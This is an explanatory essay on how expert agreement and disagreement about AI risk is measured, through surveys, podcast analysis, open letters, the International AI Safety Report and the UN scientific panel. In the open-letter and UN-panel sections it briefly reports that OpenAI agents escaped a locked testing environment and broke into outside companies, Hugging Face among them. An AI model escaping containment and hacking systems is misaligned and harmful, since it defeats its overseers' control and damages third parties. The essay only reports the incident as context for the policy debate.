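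Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out large mammals. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This difference is similar to the one between the two ways of answering the question about the die.

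The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Its findings therefore apply more to sceptics with a record of accurate forecasts than to sceptical AI researchers. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI's progress on many tests, which is a reason to doubt their forecast of 2450 but doesn't prove that they are wrong about extinction.

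### Causes, forecasts and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) compared opponents' arguments without bringing the opponents together. It used episodes of Lex Fridman's long-interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model combined their results.

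The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched for the premises on which each pair disagreed. Some of these disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled a deeper one, and the rest are "root" disagreements. The table shows each kind of premise's share of the guests' statements and of the root disagreements. The first example is paraphrased from LeCun and the next three from Yampolskiy. Both men accept the last one.

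| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its user | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | About 5% | About 4% |
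| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causal claims and predictions. If the sceptics merely lacked information, one would expect more disputes about facts. However, guests on a three-hour AI podcast have probably read more about AI's risks than the average researcher.

The method has limits. One interviewer chose all the guests, and not all of them are AI researchers. In the whole collection, 76 per cent of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the models had to fill in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That suggests the extraction is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. The shares also give every disagreement equal weight, though a single dispute about how fast AI will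 improve may matter more than ten others.

I would be most careful with the low figure for values.

Researchers don't defend human extinction on podcasts. Their values are more likely to differ on how much caution a 2 per cent chance of it justifies, or whether to deal with today's harms first. Koçak and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that they also used their models to look for unstated values, and that the adversarial collaboration led to a similar conclusion.

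Definitions may also matter more than the table suggests. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety charity. One group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own, better successors. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Nearly everyone in the room was worried, but about different things. Conitzer's explanation for the range of suggestions is that members were imagining different kinds of AI. Some had in mind a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts freely in the physical world, and others one whose thinking people could not follow at all.

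### Universities and AI companies

Where researchers work also partly predicts what they think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

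The company researchers said that they regularly discussed such scenarios at work and that their managers encouraged it. One PhD student said that a person who raises them in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding.

Conitzer traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised far too much. Computer scientists learned to value rigorous results over predictions. They also learned that intelligence isn't quite what they had thought. For decades this meant that methods worked worse than people hoped, but lately some have worked much better than expected, so the habit of discounting bold predictions is no longer safe. Conitzer adds that academics and futurists were easy to tell apart at a 2017 meeting but are now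 harder to distinguish, because AI can do so much that even cautious academics have less need to speculate.

The people Field and colleagues interviewed gave three explanations for the confidence inside companies. Staff have watched AI improve and seen one objection after another fail. "Deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. And companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Each would produce the same pattern in interviews, but only the first is evidence about AI.

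Financial incentives can push researchers toward different positions. Investors may like to hear that a product will be immensely powerful, but Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do. Academics need grants and the approval of reviewers, and some safety researchers depend on funders who worry about extinction. One can allege a financial motive for almost any position in this debate, which makes the allegation less useful.

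The interviews are more useful for finding possible explanations than for measuring a divide. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also searched for authors who had written about self-improving AI, so the academics they interviewed had probably thought about it more than most of their peers. The divide between a leading company and an ordinary computer science department could therefore be larger than the one they found.

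### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that the makers of a technology are quite uncertain about it because they know what can go wrong. He argues that uncertainty is lowest among people one step away, who rely on the technology or promote it without seeing its faults, and rises again among outsiders. The trough is this low point on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect makers to trust a technology most and those who know nothing about it to fear it.

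The alarm that laboratory staff voiced in 2026 seems to fit this explanation. Field's survey offers a little more support. On average, industry respondents were more inclined than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale). That would fit if most of them work one step away from the most advanced models, building products with AI rather than training those models. But the survey had fewer than twenty industry respondents, and the label "industry" covers both kinds of work.

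MacKenzie's theory fits insiders' views on whether advanced AI will be safe better than their views on whether it is coming. As the theory predicts, the people closest to the technology are the least confident that it will be safe, and many staff at the leading companies doubt that it will be. But they are also the most confident that it is coming, more so than academics.

On at least one question, the people furthest from the technology were less worried than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP groups for the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public.

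Myanna Lahsen found other problems with the theory when she studied climate modellers. It was often hard to tell a model's producers from its users, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' flaws. The same difficulty arises at AI companies, which employ people to train models, test them for dangers and sell them. Working closely with a system can make someone better informed about it or more attached to it, so even survey results that fit the trough perfectly would not prove that the insiders are right.

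A better test would follow the same researchers as they move between universities and companies. If they become alarmed only after joining a company, what they see there is a likely cause. If they were alarmed before joining, the companies are attracting worried people. Field and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had left leading companies and found their views on the path to automated AI research mixed, but single interviews with four people can't show what changed their minds or when.

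## Open letters and signed statements

The organisers of an open letter write a statement and then look for people to sign it, whereas a pollster asks a question and reports how many people gave each answer. The organisers usually choose wording that people can accept for quite different reasons, and approach famous people first. They then publish the number of signatures without saying how many people saw the text and declined to sign. The result can look like agreement across a whole field.

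### The pause letter

The best-known letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. In it, FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter's reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", so a reader worried about only one of these had grounds to sign.

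FLI had approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

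The signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Baeza-Yates expected the letter to have an impact because of who else had signed, which shows why organisers begin with famous names. The people who replied to Struckman and Kupiec may have had more doubts than other signatories, but the interviews still show that someone can sign a letter without agreeing with its text.

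The number of signatures is also uncertain. FLI counts 31,810, while Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 within two months. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI then began to verify new signatures.

The footnotes also created an appearance of agreement. FLI cited a dozen pieces of research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work was cited had expressed concern. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing people only means claiming that they support a particular sentence. That is the normal rule in academic writing, but readers of a petition can easily confuse the people it cites with those who signed it.

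The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms isn't quite fair, since FLI had warned of machine-made propaganda and proposed watermarks for synthetic media, an idea Gebru and her colleagues supported. Their objection to letting academics decide is harder to answer. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as gig workers and content moderators, and a letter that relies on the standing of experts gives those people no special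 voice.

The labs did not pause as the open letter had asked. According to *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, nearly everyone at a US Senate hearing on military AI thought the letter unwise. But within days of its release, campaign groups in America and Europe pressed lawmakers to rein in OpenAI, a response closer to what many signatories had wanted.

### Twenty-two words

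On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another charity, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. In 22 words, it says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside ...". It proposes no policy and cites no research, and lacks most of the features that had drawn criticism in March.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), wanted a short text that could unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He said a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that CAIS first shared the statement with a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, before it reached the big AI companies. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

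Eric Horvitz, who convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed the one-sentence statement. He could have signed without changing his mind, because the statement gives no probability.

CAIS and the press then made the sentence stronger. The headline of the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article put it "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The statement's word, "alongside", is weaker, because risks can all be priorities without being equally dangerous. The press release also described the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures can only show who believes that.

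Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. He hoped to correct the belief that there were only a handful of "doomers", and the list of signatories is good evidence against that belief. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* goes further, inferring from this and other letters that there is "widespread agreement among AI leaders" that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention. That is reasonable if "leaders" means the heads of the top companies and the most-cited scientists, with LeCun and the rest of Meta's leadership as exceptions. Surveys are better evidence of what researchers in general think, despite their low response rates.

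### A ban until scientists agree

FLI went further on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. One FLI page lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another lists 134,015. Because members of the public can sign, the total reflects the campaign's reach more than the views of scientists.

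The signatories disagree about whether they called for a ban. Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Russell's comment appears in FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). In the same release, Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The list of signatories shows only that some experts want a ban. The 95 per cent appears to be everyone except the 5 per cent who told FLI's pollsters that they supported the status quo of unregulated development. On the poll question closest to the statement, 64 per cent favoured holding off until scientists agree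 that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

Under the first condition of FLI's proposal, disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place, so the people who want to build superintelligence would have to persuade the doubters. This is an unusual use of expert consensus. People often point to disagreement among experts as a reason not to regulate yet, as some did in the fight over California's SB 1047, which was also the subject of open letters.

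How hard that would be depends on what "broad" means, which the statement doesn't define. If governments borrowed the 80 per cent threshold that some doctors use for "high" consensus, they could lift the ban while almost one in five of the relevant scientists still expected a disaster. A 97 per cent threshold would let 4 per cent of the scientists block superintelligence for ever. Someone would also have to decide which scientists count. AI companies employ many of those who know the systems best, and including or excluding them could determine the result. AI has no established body for forming a scientific consensus, as Bommasani pointed out, so a government that adopted the condition would first have to create one.

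The words "will be done safely" also create a difficulty, because scientists might agree that a design can be controlled but disagree about whether a company in a hurry would build it properly. The second question is partly about business and politics, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

### A letter from inside the companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement leaves open whether anyone should use these tools to slow development.

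The count stood at 1,134 on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and soon reached 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Seventy signatories added comments, and their reasons vary a great deal:

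- Leo Gao of OpenAI sees "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and says that people must slow it down to survive.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option in case it becomes so.
- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, and would rather have a careful plan than a panicked one.
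- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead, and opposes slowing down while competitors advance.

Some signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter would probably withdraw their support as soon as a government proposed an actual slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admires the drafting for retaining their support and calls one phrase, "address emerging risks", "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase could refer either to today's misbehaving models or to the end of humanity. Both describe how broader wording attracts more signatories but reveals less about what each of them believes.

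Some reporters did not distinguish between asking for the means to slow AI and asking to slow it now. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI. By contrast, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the workers wanted tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary.

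### The missing denominator

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see "consensus across labs". Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, checked how much of each company had signed by the evening of the first day, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
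| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The Google row is unreliable because the letter lists the employer of most of these signatories only as "Google", and some of them work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Axios (2026), reporting on an earlier staff letter, put the workforce of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000. The 199 signatures are about 0.1 per cent of that number.

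None of these percentages measures support, because people who don't sign a letter may still agree with it, just as people who ignore a survey may share the respondents' views. Signing implies at least formal agreement, so across the three companies, anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent of staff could support the request. A survey with the same response rate would at least record some of the people who disagree.

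A list of names shows that particular people were willing to support particular words in public. It can refute the claim that no serious expert holds a view, and famous names do that as well as a thousand unknown ones. It doesn't show how common the view is, how strongly the signatories hold it, why they hold it or whether they are right. A single list also can't show a trend, although Fortune (2026) treated this one as a sign that concern was "ramping up".

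### Common knowledge

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, saw a different use for the list and signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, whereas in everyday speech the term means whatever most people know.

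A public signed statement can help people act together even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 engineers think it is moving too fast. Each of the 60 would complain publicly if at least 30 others did, but each believes that hardly anyone agrees, so nobody complains. If a pollster privately emails them the true figure, they may still keep waiting, because none can be sure that the others received the email. If the 60 names appear on a public website, each engineer learns that many colleagues are worried and that those colleagues know it too, so they can act together.

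A letter from Google and OpenAI staff about military AI in early 2026 also aimed to create common knowledge. It said that the government was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (2026). The statements of 2023 and 2025 give the same aim.

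This aim doesn't depend on knowing what share of experts signed, which makes it a better defence of open letters than any claim about consensus. But a letter can create common knowledge only of its own content. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people in America and China would learn that those in the other country "also think we need to slow this down", but Hadfield, for one, doesn't think so yet. Anonymous signatures help less, since colleagues can't tell whom to approach. All but 18 of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so American readers learned almost nothing about opinion inside Chinese companies.

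Common knowledge may not be enough for the companies either. If each would prefer to slow down once its rivals did, knowing this about one another could solve the problem. But if each would gain most by racing ahead while the others slowed down, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They could all know that everyone prefers a general slowdown and still expect cheating. They would then need ways to check on each other and punish cheating, which are the kind of tools the letter requests.

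### Rival letters and refusals

People who disagree with a letter can write their own, as scientists did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2023 the software organisation Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which argues that public access and scrutiny make AI safer and that rushed regulation could concentrate power. Its 1,821 signatories include LeCun and Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund. Mozilla's text also uses the phrase "a global priority", but to call for openness. The signatories acknowledge that their views are "sometimes divergent", even about how to release open models, so their agreement is as limited as in the letters they are answering.

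The two lists don't divide the field into two camps. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both Mozilla's statement and the CAIS one. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter supporting open models in July 2026, four days before the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared. OpenAI soon endorsed the employees' letter too. Anthropic also endorsed it but did not sign Nvidia's, as Willison (2026) noted. A company can consistently want both open models and a way to slow the most advanced ones, though supporting both also requires little of it.

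### Who gains from a warning

LeCun refused to sign and, in a post that Futurism reported, also accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", which means getting rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Ng similarly argues that large companies call AI dangerous so that governments will restrict the free models that compete with theirs, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026). Both men have interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Ng invests in AI start-ups.

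Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that the pause would mainly have stopped OpenAI, giving signatories' employers time to catch up. Elon Musk signed the letter just after founding a rival, xAI, which he had not yet announced, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's motives are open to suspicion, but they can't explain why retired professors signed.

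Defenders reply that company signatories ask for limits on their own employers. *Pacing the Frontier* concerns automated AI research at the frontier, which only a few rich companies can do, so a limit there would bind them before any start-up. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed while saying he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. Defenders also say it would be a strange publicity stunt to advertise a product by admitting that it had broken into another company.

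The reply works better for individuals than for companies. A rule that slows every company also protects the leader's position. A sincere company would ask for such a rule because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, but a cynical one might ask for the same rule to keep its lead, so the request doesn't reveal a company's motive. Companies' responses to the rules governments actually draft are better evidence. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged governments to regulate AI and signed the extinction statement. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

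## International scientific reports on AI

For an official report, a group of experts tries to reach agreement by working through the evidence and arguing over drafts for months, whereas people who sign an open letter accept somebody else's wording. The best-known such report on AI is the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but the report recommends no policies.

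### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

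In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced this second edition. A team of just over 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so neither a government's nominee nor a company could force a change.

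Governments nominate members of the advisory panel but not the writers. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated members, including the UK, China, India, France and Japan, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States backed the first report, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

Backing the report commits a government to very little. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual contributor or even the chair. This is another case of joint acceptance in Gilbert's sense. Publicity made the agreement sound stronger. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* described the report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts, but most of them only advised on it or reviewed it.

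### How the report words agreement and disagreement

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the report's procedures, under which contributors should work towards a consensus. If they still disagree, the report can note dissenting views. It should also explain where and why experts outside the group disagree.

Bommasani quotes the first edition's statement that "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging open AI models by their "marginal" risk, which is the danger they add to what people could already do without them. The agreement covers only the method, and experts still disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

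The second edition uses different language for the unsettled question of how fast AI will improve before 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". Unlike the first passage, which describes what experts think, this one lists possible futures without mentioning experts or giving probabilities. A reader can't tell whether the field is split three ways or nearly everyone expects the same thing and a few people wanted the alternatives included.

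The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids this problem by defining its terms for likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. AI experts could adopt these terms, but they have no common method for estimating the probabilities. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report moves in this direction by drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

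Recommending no policies makes agreement easier. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Which mistake is worse depends partly on values and on what a country stands to gain from AI. China and the EU, which regulate AI quite differently, can support the same summary of the evidence but would be unlikely to support the same list of laws.

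### Lessons from the IPCC

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has since published six full assessments. It is the obvious model for the AI reports, including a newer series from the UN, but their procedures differ from it in important ways:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau selects authors whom governments and organisations have nominated | Governments nominate advisers, but not writers | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
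| Who controls the wording | Governments edit the summary line by line, and scientists can veto changes | The writing team, under its chair | The panel |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he says that governments can damage a report's scientific credibility if they have too much influence over it, but may ignore the report if they have none.

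Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which gives them a stake in the result. Once they have approved a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations, according to Bommasani. The process is slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The AI reports do not need this approval, but no government has to accept their findings, so the United States could decline to back the 2026 edition. Under the IPCC's procedure, it could have contested the summary line by line, which would have taken longer but might have committed it to the approved text.

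### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

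The UN General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. The UK voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The request was reasonable because the resolution that created the panel didn't explain how the panel would get its rules.

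The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. It adds that their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

The panel is most useful where it sets conflicting results side by side, which tells readers more than a statement that economists disagree. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel suggests that the same technology may have different effects under different institutions, and says that research does not yet support a clear conclusion about how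 AI affects labour markets.

Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it doesn't always manage this. In a passage on chatbots and children, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation. UN officials went further. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a United Nations press release that the report had made certain realities "impossible to set aside". Guterres is entitled to draw political conclusions from a scientific report, but they are his own and not the panel's.

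By late 2026 the panel had also published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI revealed the incident. Such briefs let the panel respond quickly, but Oweke points out that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

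### Authors, scope and speed

A report's conclusions depend partly on who writes it. Nearly all the writers of the 2026 Safety Report worked at institutions in Europe or North America. Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia nominated advisers, but advisers can only comment on a draft that others have framed. The UN panel is much better balanced geographically, with members from countries including Burkina Faso, Chile and Pakistan. But Oweke counts four of its 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, and doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. None of the Safety Report's writers listed such a company as an employer.

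Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so his public support for prohibiting superintelligence gives sceptics another reason for suspicion. But the report's writers and senior advisers disagree with one another. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who expects the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the call for a prohibition, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey.

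The two projects are also not fully independent. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel's report cites the Safety Report repeatedly and takes the "evidence dilemma" from it. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

The choice of topics can mislead readers too. The first Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and harm to the environment. The second omits these to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN panel covers broader concerns. This division is sensible, but anyone who reads only the Safety Report could conclude that experts worry mainly about those systems. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI.

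In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the UN's scientific panel defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. He fears that policies based on the panel's report will repeat the omission. "Erases" is too strong, since the panel writes at length about the power of a few companies and calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of some harms. But lawmakers often copy definitions, and they may leave out the chapters that qualify them.

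The most serious objection to these reports is that they are too slow. The panel reports that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At those rates, the length grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year, so an annual report on this trend is badly out of date by the time the next one appears. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would multiply the length by more than a thousand.

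One of the Safety Report's findings was out of date within about three months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May METR's figure for the Mythos preview was just over three hours. The two figures may rest on slightly different definitions of reliability, but that could hardly explain a sixfold difference. Findings about why safety tests fail, or who controls the supply of chips, should stay accurate for longer.

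### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They never have to approve a common text. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 kinds of risk from AI.

The 272 experts recruited for the survey came from 37 countries, although 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Some volunteered through a public form. Others were among 826 people who were invited, of whom 163 completed the survey. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

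For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
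|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The order means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. Environmental harm is not among the five, but the experts gave it a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts, as high as any risk in the table. Environmental harm is also one of the subjects that the 2026 Safety Report dropped.

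The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel gave a global catastrophe by the same year a 0.3 per cent chance, but the two results are not directly comparable because LEAP defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues counted any of more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody.

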